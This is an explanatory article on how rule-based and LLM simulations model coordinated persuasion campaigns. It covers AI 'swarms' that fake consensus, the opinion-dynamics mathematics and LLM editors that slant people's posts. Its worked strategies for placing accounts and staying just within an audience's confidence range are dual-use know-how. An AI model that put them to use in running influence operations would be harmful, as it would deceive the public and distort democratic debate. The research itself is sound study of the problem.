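# What agent-based and LLM simulations show about coordinated persuasion campaigns

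## Campaigns, networks and the two kinds of simulation

A coordinated persuasion campaign is an attempt to shift opinion in a social network using many accounts under common direction. A government, party, company or hired contractor may be behind it, and paid staff, software or willing supporters may operate the accounts. Researchers study these campaigns on real platforms, in experiments with volunteers and in computer simulations with populations of artificial users. Much of this work concerns how many accounts a campaign needs. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined how many organized accounts must act together before coordinated behavior appears at all. Whether those accounts then change anyone's mind is a separate and harder question.

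Definitions of coordination differ, and the differences have practical effects. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) surveyed 125 papers and the large platforms' rules and found little agreement. Facebook's 2019 rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" centers on fake accounts. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved masses of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and left the seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under that rule, partly because they used no fake accounts. For a simulation, how a campaign is organized matters more than whether its accounts are fake. A campaign needs a goal and someone directing many accounts toward it, but it doesn't need fake identities or even false statements. Fans who spontaneously rally to a public figure count as coordinated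 in the survey's broad sense, but they are not a campaign because nobody directs them.

A single persuasive message is much simpler to study than a campaign. An experimenter can measure its effect by comparing a reader's opinion before and after reading it. A campaign adds repetition, timing and the impression that several people have reached the same view independently. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, argue that nobody can identify a campaign from isolated messages, because each post may look ordinary and only the pattern across accounts and over time reveals the campaign. A single automated account, or bot, lacks that pattern however often it posts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) classes a single fake account as inauthentic but uncoordinated, on the grounds that manipulation must reach a great many users to succeed, which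 takes a large joint effort. So evidence that chatbots write persuasive text is not enough to predict how a thousand chatbot accounts would affect a network.

### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* on 22 January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues warned of campaigns in which AI agents run the accounts with very little human oversight. Each agent in a "swarm" keeps a lasting identity and a memory. The agents share a goal but vary their tone and content, adjust to reactions, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition and rigid scripts, which is how investigators caught them.

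The danger Schroeder and colleagues stress most is *synthetic consensus*, an engineered illusion that most people agree. Swarm accounts settle in separate communities, express the same view in each community's own style, and like posts that support it. Readers in each community then see what looks like a broad, independent majority. Schroeder and colleagues say people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, so the illusion can work even when no single post is convincing. A crowd's judgment is also informative only to the extent that its members judge independently, and a thousand accounts run by one operator carry roughly as much information as one.

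This article, a Policy Forum piece in *Science*, makes a policy argument and reports no new experiment. Its authors call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. They cite numbers for the effect of only one campaign, the Russian Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of what the agency posted, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The authors see this as an example of the limits of human labor, which AI could lift. A sceptic could conclude instead that such campaigns do little however much is spent on them, and the article has no data to settle the question.

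In October, some of the same researchers reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first. They also defined a swarm more narrowly. Under their definition, a flood of AI-written political posts is not by itself a swarm, and neither is a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, though the latter is certainly a campaign.

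### Who hears whom, and what counts as an opinion

Researchers model the platform as a network. Each account is a *node*, also called an agent, and each *link* is a channel through which one agent hears another. Links often have a direction. If Beth follows Amir, his posts can reach her, but hers don't reach him unless he follows back. Many models also give each link a weight for how much the listener trusts the speaker.

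The network contains two kinds of agent. An *ordinary agent* can change its opinion, and the study measures that change. A *committed agent* promotes one opinion and never changes it; researchers also call it a "stubborn agent" or "zealot". The *campaign share*, *p*, is the fraction of all agents that are committed agents working for the campaign. In a network of 50 such agents and 950 ordinary ones, *p* is 5 percent.

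The share alone doesn't account for position in the network. Fifty accounts with no followers reach nobody unless the platform's search or recommendations show their posts to people. Olejnik and colleagues therefore distinguish three events: an account publishes a post, the platform makes the post visible to someone, and that person sees it. Only the last is an *exposure*, defined as one encounter of an ordinary agent with one campaign message.

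Models represent an opinion either as a number on a scale, say from 0 for complete opposition to 100 for complete support, or as a choice between options, such as yes and no. On a scale, an agent can move a little at a time, whereas an agent with a choice either keeps it or drops it. A model that records only yes or no would therefore miss a large shift from 20 to 40, because the agent would still vote no.

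### Four meanings of "shifting opinion"

The simplest outcome is the *mean shift*, the change in ordinary agents' average opinion compared with the same network without a campaign. The comparison is needed because opinions also drift without a campaign. A second possible outcome is that a majority switches to the campaign's side, which is what matters in a referendum. A third, which some operators want, is a rise in *polarization*, the spread of opinions across the population. Polarization is usually measured by variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and it can rise while the average stays the same, as when half the population moves up by 20 points and the other half moves down by 20.

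Finally, a campaign may change what people say without changing what they believe. Someone who thinks everyone else agrees may join in or fall silent, but still give their old answer in a private questionnaire. Synthetic consensus could plausibly produce a lot of this conformity and silence. It can also mislead observers who use social media to judge public opinion. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues raise that risk for African countries, where a journalist or election monitor might mistake manufactured agreement among the minority who are online for national opinion.

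A small invented network shows how much these outcomes can differ. Ten residents of a town discuss a new road on a local forum. Opinions run from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 would vote yes. Four supporters are at 60, two waverers at 45 and four opponents at 25, and their opinions don't change without a campaign. Two committed agents then join in favor of the road, making *p* 2 out of 12, or about 17 percent. Only the four supporters follow the agents, and the campaign moves each supporter from 60 to 90. Two of the opponents follow the supporters and, after seeing their enthusiastic posts, begin to post mild approval, at 60, while their private opinions stay at 25.

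| Ten ordinary agents | No campaign | Campaign: private opinions | Campaign: posted opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 43 | 55 | 62 |
| Above 50 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Variance | 246 | 870 | 646 |

The campaign did well by mean shift, since the average private opinion rose 12 points and crossed the midpoint. The road still loses the vote six to four, because only people who were already voting yes changed their opinions. Polarization more than tripled. A researcher who had only the forum posts would report a new majority in favor, and a model that stored opinions as yes or no would show no private change.

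Who follows the campaign accounts matters just as much. Suppose the two waverers follow them, rather than the supporters, and each waverer moves from 45 to 55 while nobody else is affected. The average rises by only 2 points and the variance only to 270, but the road now wins by six to four, even though the campaign share is the same in both cases. The number of accounts a campaign needs therefore depends on which outcome is measured and who follows the accounts.

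### Why researchers simulate

Real campaigns have become harder to study directly because outsiders can see less of what happens on the platforms. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Some access still exists. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), the smaller platform Bluesky keeps an open interface, and X gives free access for certain research under the European Union's Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to open public data to approved researchers.

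However, the data that platforms provide through official channels can be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, set up puppet accounts on Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and recorded everything the platforms sent them, over 4,000 posts. They then requested the same posts through the companies' research interfaces, which left out up to about half of the public content and up to about 83 percent of the accompanying metadata. Both companies have since revised their access rules, so the gap may now be smaller or larger.

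Even complete data on a real campaign would not be enough to measure the mean shift, because they record only what happened, and the mean shift compares that with what would have happened without the campaign. In a simulation, the researcher can run the network once with the campaign and once without the campaign agents, keeping everything else the same. The second run is the *matched baseline*.

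Researchers could make the comparison in real online communities by running a secret campaign in some and leaving others alone, but they would be deceiving people who never agreed to take part. A milder experiment has already drawn ethical objections. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers, without telling members or moderators, used several accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. The invented personas included a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The university judged the risks minimal and the insights important, but the lead researcher received a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, Reddit's legal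 chief called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the researchers decided not to publish. A covert attempt to fake a consensus would be much harder to defend, because the people on r/ChangeMyView had at least asked to hear opposing arguments.

### Rule-based models and LLM social simulations

In a rule-based model, the researcher writes down how an agent's opinion responds to what it hears. Suppose each agent moves halfway toward the average opinion of the accounts it follows. An ordinary agent at 40 that follows accounts at 50, 60 and 100 would move to 55, halfway to their average of 70. If the agent at 100 is committed, it stays at 100 and pulls its followers toward that opinion again in the next round. Because nothing else happens in the model, a laptop can run it for very large populations, and for the simpler rules a mathematician can prove where opinions will end up.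 But the results can be no more accurate than the rule, and the messages have no content, so a brilliant argument and a clumsy slogan have the same effect unless the researcher adds a number to distinguish them.

An LLM social simulation does model what posts say. Each simulated user is an *LLM agent*. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, receives a persona and the posts visible to that account, and generates what the user does next. Olejnik and colleagues ran their system, IO Factory, with up to 100,000 agents. IO Factory combines the two approaches. Language models produce the posts and assess each exposure, but a fixed rule then decides how far the exposed agent's opinion moves. The team compares each campaign run with a matched baseline and states that the result does not estimate persuasion in the real world. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are more hopeful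 about the method, writing that agent-based simulation "may be the only reliable window into how these systems behave", by which they mean the swarms. The case for simulating swarms is fairly strong, since a simulated AI campaigner and a real one could run on the same model. The case is weaker for ordinary users, because a language model has to stand in for a human being.

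## Averaging models and fixed-opinion agents

The oldest rule-based models assume that people average what they hear. An agent that moves halfway toward the average of the accounts it follows is already using a rule of this kind. The general version is the *DeGroot model*, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own:

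x_i(t+1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent *i*'s opinion after round *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight w_ij is how much agent *i* trusts agent *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and stay the same every round.

Without committed agents, a network that follows this rule ends in complete agreement if a chain of listening leads from every agent to every other and agents keep some weight on their own last opinion. If the second condition fails, two agents who hear only each other could swap opinions forever. An average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. When an agent with the highest opinion hears a lower one, it moves down, and the agents who listen to it then move down a little too. This pull spreads to everyone, so the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks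 toward zero.

The opinion the agents settle on is a weighted average of their starting opinions, with more weight on central agents. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) describes a result proved by the economists Golub and Jackson. If the starting opinions are independent noisy estimates of some fact, and no agent is too central, a large network settles close to the truth even though its agents only average opinions.

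### One committed agent is enough, eventually

That consequence depends on everyone following the rule. Amir and colleagues show that if a single agent in a finite connected network never updates, all the others end up with its opinion. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, proved that this happens even if only one ordinary agent trusts the fixed-opinion agent directly, as long as the ordinary agents are all linked to one another. They also proved it for a noisier model in which agents post only yes or no, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on their leaning.

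The reason is that an ordinary agent's opinion is a blend of the opinions it heard last round, and each of those is a blend from the round before. If we trace these blends back, any part that reaches the committed agent stops there, because that agent took its opinion from nobody. The more rounds we trace back, the more of the ordinary agent's opinion comes from the committed agent.

To express the same argument in algebra, let *Q* be the matrix of the ordinary agents' trust in one another and *r* the column of their trust in the committed agent. After *n* rounds, the ordinary agents' starting opinions have weight Qⁿ, which shrinks to zero. The committed agent's opinion has weight (I + Q + Q² + … + Qⁿ⁻¹)·r, where I is the identity matrix, and this approaches (I − Q)⁻¹·r. Every entry of this limit is exactly 1 because each agent's weights add up to 1. The same holds for any number of committed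 agents who share one opinion, provided every ordinary agent listens to at least one of them, directly or through other agents.

The theorem describes the end state and leaves out how long it takes to get there. The simplest case that shows the timing is a network where everyone hears everyone equally, ordinary agents start at 0, and the campaign sits at 1 with share *p*. Each round, an ordinary agent's new opinion is *p* times 1 plus (1 − *p*) times the ordinary agents' current opinion. Its distance from the campaign therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − *p* every round, which gives

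x(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

At a campaign share of 5 percent, ordinary agents pass the halfway point after about 14 rounds. At 1 percent they need 69, and with one committed agent in a network of a million they would need roughly 693,000. A campaign with a deadline therefore needs a large enough share, about 2.3 percent to reach halfway by round 30 and about 6.7 percent to reach it by round 10. The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If a round is a day, 69 rounds take about ten weeks; if people reconsider a political issue once a month, they take almost six years.

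People may also become harder to persuade as they see more posts. In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Hunter and Zaman (2018) let each agent give less and less weight to new posts. They found that this doesn't change the final opinions, provided the weight doesn't fall too fast. The result holds even when an agent's opinion is the plain average of every post it has ever seen. But this averaging can make a campaign much slower. If agents in the example above average in this way and see one randomly chosen post per round, a 5 percent campaign needs more than half a million rounds to reach halfway instead of 14.

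### Opposition and anchoring

Few campaigns have the field to themselves. Suppose a second group of committed agents, with share *q*, holds out at 0. Ordinary agents now settle where the two pulls balance:

x* = p / (p + q)

When fixed-opinion agents make up 5 percent on one side and 1 percent on the other, the final opinion is 0.83. It is also 0.83 with 1 percent against 0.2 percent, though it takes longer to get there. The final opinion depends only on the ratio of the two sides. The ordinary agents' starting opinions do not affect it, a feature that *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) describes as common to a family of models with stubborn users.

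It is a strange feature for a model of people. As Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, point out, real groups often end in lasting disagreement, which plain averaging in a connected network can't produce without committed agents. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a remedy in 1990. In the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, each agent keeps some weight on the opinion it started with:

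x_i(t+1) = λ·(weighted average of what agent i hears) + (1 − λ)·x_i(0)

The *susceptibility* λ is the weight an agent gives to others, and it can differ between agents. At λ = 1 the rule is DeGroot's again, and at λ = 0 nobody ever listens. In the example where everyone hears everyone, with no opposing agents, opinions now settle at

x* = λp / (1 − λ(1 − p))

A 5 percent campaign would convert everyone under plain averaging. In this model, it moves ordinary agents from 0 to about 0.05 if λ is 0.5, and to 0.31 if λ is 0.9. By the same formula, moving them to the halfway point takes a campaign share of (1 − λ)/λ.

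| Susceptibility λ | Final opinion at p = 1% | Final opinion at p = 5% | Share needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1% |
| 1 (DeGroot) | 1 | 1 | any share above zero |

Anchoring has the same effect as giving each agent a committed opponent who influences only that agent, always holds the agent's original view, and has weight 1 − λ. This is why real opponents matter less once agents are anchored. At λ = 0.9, adding a 5 percent opposition to a 5 percent campaign lowers the final opinion from 0.31 to 0.24, whereas under plain averaging it falls from 1 to 0.5. Anchored opinions also settle sooner, because they move less before the influences of the campaign and the anchor balance.

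Even in these very simple models, the number of accounts a campaign needs varies with the assumptions. One is enough if people are fully susceptible, nobody opposes the campaign and time is unlimited. If people give half their weight to the view they started with, no achievable number brings them from 0 to the midpoint. The required share changes elevenfold between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99, a difference that would be hard to detect in a questionnaire.

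There is little evidence on the true value of susceptibility where it matters most, on platforms where most posts come from strangers. Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019) note in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation* that experiments have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. Researchers have also fitted such equations to LLM agents. But a susceptibility measured in a discussion group may not apply to these platforms.

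### Where the committed agents sit

In a real network, people hear a few hundred accounts at most, and those accounts differ from person to person. Hunter and Zaman describe the resulting balance with an analogy to an electrical circuit, which earlier researchers had also used. An agent's opinion corresponds to the voltage at a point in the circuit, and the rate at which one agent's posts reach another corresponds to how well a wire conducts. Committed agents are voltage sources, each fixed at its own value. Every other point settles at the voltage where the currents flowing in and out cancel, which means that every ordinary agent ends at the weighted average of the opinions it hears. In an unopposed campaign, all the sources have the same voltage, so the whole circuit takes on that voltage and no current flows. The analogy is less exact on platforms where following goes one way, but the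 balance condition still holds.

A network with two ordinary agents shows why position matters. Ana hears her friend Bo and a campaign account fixed at 1. Bo hears Ana and an opponent fixed at 0. Neither Ana nor Bo is anchored and all weights are equal, so Ana settles at 2/3 and Bo at 1/3, an average of 0.5. If the campaign adds a second account that only Ana hears, she moves to 0.8 and Bo to 0.4, and the average rises to 0.6. If only Bo hears the new account, Ana still moves to 0.8, but Bo moves to 0.6 and the average rises to 0.7. The extra account therefore raises the average twice as much when it reaches Bo, whom the campaign had not yet reached directly.

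Hunter and Zaman tested where to place a committed agent in two networks of Twitter users, one of about 105,000 people discussing Brexit and one of about 40,000 discussing the French *gilets jaunes* protests. They trained a neural network to score each tweet's opinion and treated users with very extreme average scores as committed. They added one more committed agent, which posted at an average rate, and chose which users would follow it. Choosing followers by their effect on the whole network's final opinions worked better than choosing people who had many followers or posted often. The mean opinion rose steeply over roughly the first 100 followers and more slowly after that.

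With 100 well-chosen followers, the added agent moved 1,197 Brexit users and 403 *gilets jaunes* users over the midpoint. That is remarkable for a single account, but it is only about 1.5 percent and 1 percent of the ordinary users. The calculation also assumes the hardest step, getting the chosen people to follow the account and keep listening to it. The results describe the final balance of opinion, not how long it takes to get there.

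In the *gilets jaunes* data, about 74 percent of ordinary users were above the midpoint before Hunter and Zaman added anything, even though committed opponents of the protests outnumbered committed supporters by more than ten to one. The formula p/(p + q), which uses only the number of committed users on each side, would put everyone else close to 0. Evidently, who listened to the committed users and how often they posted mattered more than how many there were.

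Network structure also affects disagreement. Baumann and colleagues placed two opposed committed agents in artificial and real networks and examined how widely the other agents' opinions spread out between them. Opinions ended up more divided in networks with sharply separated communities and less divided in those with many shortcuts between distant members. When a campaign faces opposition, the average opinion may therefore stay the same while the two sides pull their own neighborhoods further apart.

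### When bots cancel out

The same reasoning explains why a large number of bots may not change the average opinion. Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, studied a model that includes both DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's as special cases, with opinions from −1 to 1 and a stream of media signals. If bots are equally likely to hold either extreme and link to ordinary agents at random, each agent is as likely to hear one side as the other, and the two sides' effects balance. But in a simulation with 200 bots all at +1 and 800 ordinary agents already split into two camps, the entire distribution of opinions shifted toward the bots.

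Equal numbers of opposing bots cancel out only in a special case, however. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) derives the exact condition for cancellation in a model where people post yes or no and remember only some of each other's recent posts. Each bot's effect depends on how far its rate of yes posts is from the rate at which the network would settle without bots. If people would otherwise post yes 70 percent of the time, a bot that posts yes 60 percent of the time lowers that rate. A bot that posts yes 10 percent of the time is 60 points below the 70 percent rate, while one that posts yes 90 percent of the time is only 20 points above it, so it takes three of the 90 percent bots to cancel one 10 percent bot.

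The bots' influence must also cancel out for each listener separately. If supporters of a policy hear only the bots in favor and opponents hear only the bots against, bots that are balanced overall can push the two groups apart without changing the average opinion. Fraiman and colleagues' bots could not do this because they could not choose their audience by opinion. Counting the bots on each side of a real debate therefore reveals little about their effect unless we also know who sees them.

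### A biased editor instead of fake accounts

Under the averaging rule, a campaign's effect can also arise without any committed agents if something distorts opinions as they pass between people. Amir and colleagues show that with plain averaging, if everyone perceives others' opinions as very slightly higher than they are, opinions on an unbounded scale climb forever.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied a realistic source of such distortion, language models that polish people's posts. They had nine models edit human-written posts or turn arguments into posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the opinion in each text before and after, and the scores showed that the models still shifted opinions, mostly in consistent directions. Google's Gemma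 3, for example, made posts more favorable on every topic except atheism.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then put such an editor into the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the simplest version, it keeps a fraction *m* of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. Call the average change it makes to people's original opinions its one-off bias. If everyone is equally susceptible and influence in the network is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

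λ / (1 − λm)

(Their paper uses λ for stubbornness, but here it means susceptibility, as above.) At *m* = 0.95, the multiplier is about 6 for λ = 0.9 and slightly below 1 for λ = 0.5. The amplification occurs because people absorb the edited opinions and write new posts that reflect their changed opinions, and the editor then changes those posts too.

This is the same formula as for the campaign. In the network where everyone hears everyone and starts at 0, an editor that moves every post 5 percent of the way toward 1 has exactly the same effect as a 5 percent campaign share, but investigators looking for coordinated accounts would find none. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the editor as an "invisible neighbor" whom everybody hears.

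A test on a real network used a sample of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, and varied the fraction of users whose posts an LLM edited. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds and was repeated 20 times with different random draws. The editor's effect was estimated from Gemma 3's actual edits, but the users' opinions and susceptibilities were invented. Average opinion started out against abortion and stayed that way when nobody used the editor, but it became more favorable as more users did. The final difference in average opinion between 60 percent adoption and none was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This difference was largest when users were very susceptible and the population was almost evenly split, with the editor favoring the slightly smaller side.

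The figure of 8.9 is the highest across the settings Tsirtsis and colleagues tried, and a large multiple of a small bias can still be a small shift. The figure also depends on the same unknown susceptibility as the campaign formulas. No human reader took part, so the study provides good evidence that models slant the posts they edit, but much weaker evidence about how this affects a population. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform.

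In the same paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues also reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's context supported the stance of pro-life posts more often than that of pro-choice posts, by about 24 percentage points. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed one guideline, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. A platform can evidently bias such a feature, intentionally or not, with a line of instructions.

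### Weak points of the averaging rule

Most of the results above assume that weights never change. Ordinary agents give the campaign accounts as much weight in round 500 as in round 1, even though those accounts have repeated one view throughout. Real users can mute an account, unfollow it or stop believing it. If everyone in the DeGroot example halves the weight they give to campaign accounts after each round, a 5 percent campaign ends at about 0.10 instead of 1. The conclusion that any campaign eventually wins therefore also assumes that ordinary agents keep listening for as long as the campaign continues.

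The example also gives a newly created account the same weight as a friend. If people trust the campaign's accounts a tenth as much as other accounts, a 5 percent campaign under plain averaging takes about 132 rounds to reach halfway instead of 14, but it still wins. With anchoring at λ = 0.9, the same distrust cuts the campaign's final effect from 0.31 to less than 0.05. The choice between these two similar rules therefore matters more here than the number of accounts.

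A very small change to the rule can overturn the result about a single committed agent. In a model by Amir and colleagues, an agent keeps its opinion if it is within a distance ε of its neighbors' average, and otherwise moves only far enough to come within ε. They proved that on suitable large networks each bot then influences only people within a limited number of steps. If everyone hears everyone and ε = 0.01, a 5 percent campaign moves everyone else only to 0.8, and a 1 percent campaign moves no one. The theorem requires that the number of people within reach not grow too quickly as the number of steps increases. Online networks may well not meet this condition, since a few steps there can reach most users, but the single-agent result is still hard to trust if it disappears when people ignore differences of one percent.

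Messages in these models have no content. A modeler can give better messages more weight, but can't use the model to find out how much more. This is a serious gap for anyone studying what language models add to a campaign, because much of what they add is better and more varied text.

Finally, in averaging models, a message moves a listener more the further it is from the listener's own opinion. An account at 1 moves a person at 0 twice as far as an account at 0.5 does, so a campaign should always take the most extreme position available. Many people would ignore an extreme stranger, and some models have agents ignore opinions too far from their own. Under averaging, a slightly larger campaign also shifts opinion only slightly more, so a population that switches abruptly must be following some other rule.

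## Bounded-confidence models and distant opinions

In bounded-confidence models, each agent considers only opinions within a set distance ε of its own. These models therefore drop the assumption that distant opinions have the most influence. Dabarera, Premaratne and colleagues (2016) note in *Consensus in the Presence of Multiple Opinion Leaders* that this idea is close to what psychologists call a person's "latitude of acceptance".

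There are two standard versions. In the pairwise *Deffuant model*, which Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000, two randomly chosen agents meet. If their opinions are more than ε apart, nothing happens. Otherwise they move toward each other, and in the simplest form, which Goethe University Frankfurt's *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence* lets visitors run online, they meet halfway:

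x_i(t+1) = x_j(t+1) = ½·(x_i(t) + x_j(t)), if |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.2, agents at 0.4 and 0.5 both move to 0.45, while agents at 0.4 and 0.7 stay where they are.

In the *Hegselmann–Krause model*, each agent hears everyone within range at once:

x_i(t+1) = the plain average of all x_j(t) with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε, including x_i(t) itself

The update is still a weighted average, as in the DeGroot model, but the weights change every round. Someone whose opinion drifts out of range gets a weight of zero.

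### How clusters form

Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If they all hear one another equally, they agree on 0.5 after one round. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.2, the outermost agents move first, because they have neighbors on one side only. As they move inward, they get closer to the next agents and begin to influence the two in the middle. By round 5 the middle agents are 0.24 apart, up from 0.2, and no longer hear each other. One round later, three agents are at 0.33 and three at 0.67, and they stay there.

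Once a gap wider than ε opens between neighboring opinions, it never closes by itself, because agents on opposite sides no longer influence each other. The smaller ε is, the more such gaps open. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), Hegselmann and Krause ran the model with 625 agents at random starting opinions. At ε = 0.01 the run ended with 38 different opinions, at 0.15 with two camps, and at 0.25 with consensus. For the Deffuant model, *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) gives a rule of thumb of about 1/(2ε) clusters when opinions start evenly spread, or about five at ε = 0.1.

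Disagreement can therefore last without committed agents or the anchoring of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Average opinion can also shift without a campaign. When Hegselmann and Krause let agents take into account opinions further to their right than to their left, the eventual consensus moved to the right.

### A campaign out of range

Suppose nine ordinary agents are at 0.3, the confidence bound ε is 0.2, and a campaign wants to bring them to 0.8. It adds one committed agent at 0.9. The distance is 0.6, which is greater than ε, so the ordinary agents ignore it. They would also ignore a thousand more agents at 0.9.

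If the account keeps the same goal but always posts an opinion 0.2 above the group's, it posts 0.5 in the first round, and each ordinary agent moves to (9 × 0.3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.32. The account then posts 0.52, and the group moves to 0.34. At 0.02 a round, the group reaches 0.8 after 25 rounds. Five such accounts move it by 5 × 0.2/14, or about 0.07 a round, so it reaches 0.8 after 7 rounds.

In general, a campaign that makes up a share *p* of the agents and stays ε ahead of a group with a single shared opinion moves that group by *p*ε each round. The table compares this with plain averaging, where every agent gives everyone's opinion equal weight.

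| Campaign | Rounds to 0.8 under averaging | Rounds to 0.8 with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One account fixed at 0.9 | about 17 | never |
| Five accounts fixed at 0.9 | about 4 | never |
| One account fixed at 0.5 | never | never |
| One account staying 0.2 ahead | 25 | 25 |
| Five accounts staying 0.2 ahead | 7 | 7 |

So the two rules give different results only for the distant accounts. Staying close to the group takes longer than necessary under averaging, but it is the only approach in the table that works under bounded confidence, since an account fixed at 0.5 brings the group to 0.5 and no further.

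Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025) found the same contrast in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, which models a single liar who can show a different opinion to each listener. When a listener's openness doesn't depend on how distant the liar's opinion is, the best short-term strategy is usually to show each listener the extreme that pulls them toward the goal, then switch to the liar's real opinion once they are close. With bounded confidence, the liar has to show each listener an opinion at the edge of the range that listener will consider.

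The strategy requires the campaign to know ε. An account that posts 0.21 ahead of the nine agents has no effect on them, and one that stays a cautious 0.1 ahead needs 50 rounds instead of 25. Real people presumably differ in how distant an opinion they will listen to, which makes the choice harder. In simulations by Pineda and Buendía, summarized in the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), mass media persuaded most when the population had a moderate mix of confidence levels. The example also assumes that nobody becomes suspicious of an account whose views are always slightly ahead of their own.

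Siahkali, Samadi and Kebriaei (2024), in *Towards Opinion Shaping*, used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train 10 to 20 bots in a simulated network of 200 users. The bots learned a strategy that looks like the one in the example, starting near the users' average opinion and moving gradually toward the target. However, this is weak evidence about bounded confidence because the model has no fixed ε. Distance only changes the chance that two accounts interact, and by the paper's definition, the setting used in the runs reported in its tables makes contact between distant opinions more likely.

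### The campaign problem

A group that already agrees is easy to lead. When opinions are spread out, an account is in range of only some people, and moving one of them also changes who else that person hears. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) formalized this as the *campaign problem* in *Optimal Opinion Control*. A strategic agent displays one opinion per round to all voters, who take it at face value and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Knowing how many rounds it has, the agent must choose a sequence of opinions that brings as many voters as possible inside a target interval by the end. This is an *optimal control* problem, like steering a spacecraft to a destination with a limited number of engine burns.

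The test case used by Hegselmann and colleagues has 11 voters at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with ε = 0.15. Three parties stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The campaign works for the middle party, so its target range is 0.375 to 0.625. Three voters start in that range. Hegselmann and colleagues picked these numbers in a seminar because they looked simple, and expected to solve the case quickly and move on to larger ones.

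They used a method that can prove that no better strategy exists. The best possible result is 3 voters with one round, 4 with two, 5 with three, and 6 with four, five or six. Part of the proof for six rounds took a computer almost 33 hours. For seven, eight and nine rounds, they found strategies that win 8 voters but could not rule out better ones. With ten rounds, the campaign can win all 11. The same task under averaging took seconds, but that comparison is a little unfair because if all voters weigh all opinions equally, they land near 0.5 after one round whatever the strategic agent does.

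The difficulty comes from the cut-off at ε. A tiny change in the displayed opinion can add or remove a listener, which changes every later round, so nearly identical strategies can have very different results. Even rounding errors can change the outcome. An early strategy seemed to win 10 voters, but it won only 4 when Hegselmann and colleagues repeated the calculation with exact fractions.

Success in a short campaign also doesn't predict success in a longer one. In one test with random starting opinions, the campaign could win five voters in two rounds but only three in three rounds, because the voters' influence on one another undid some of the gains. In the ten-round case, planning only three to five rounds ahead won at most 8 of the 11 voters. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates its best candidate strategies, won at most 9. The strategy that won all 11 came from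 a much simpler method, which limited the agent to 12 options per round. The agent could post the center of the target or post an opinion exactly at the edge of one voter's range. The winning order of these posts has no visible pattern.

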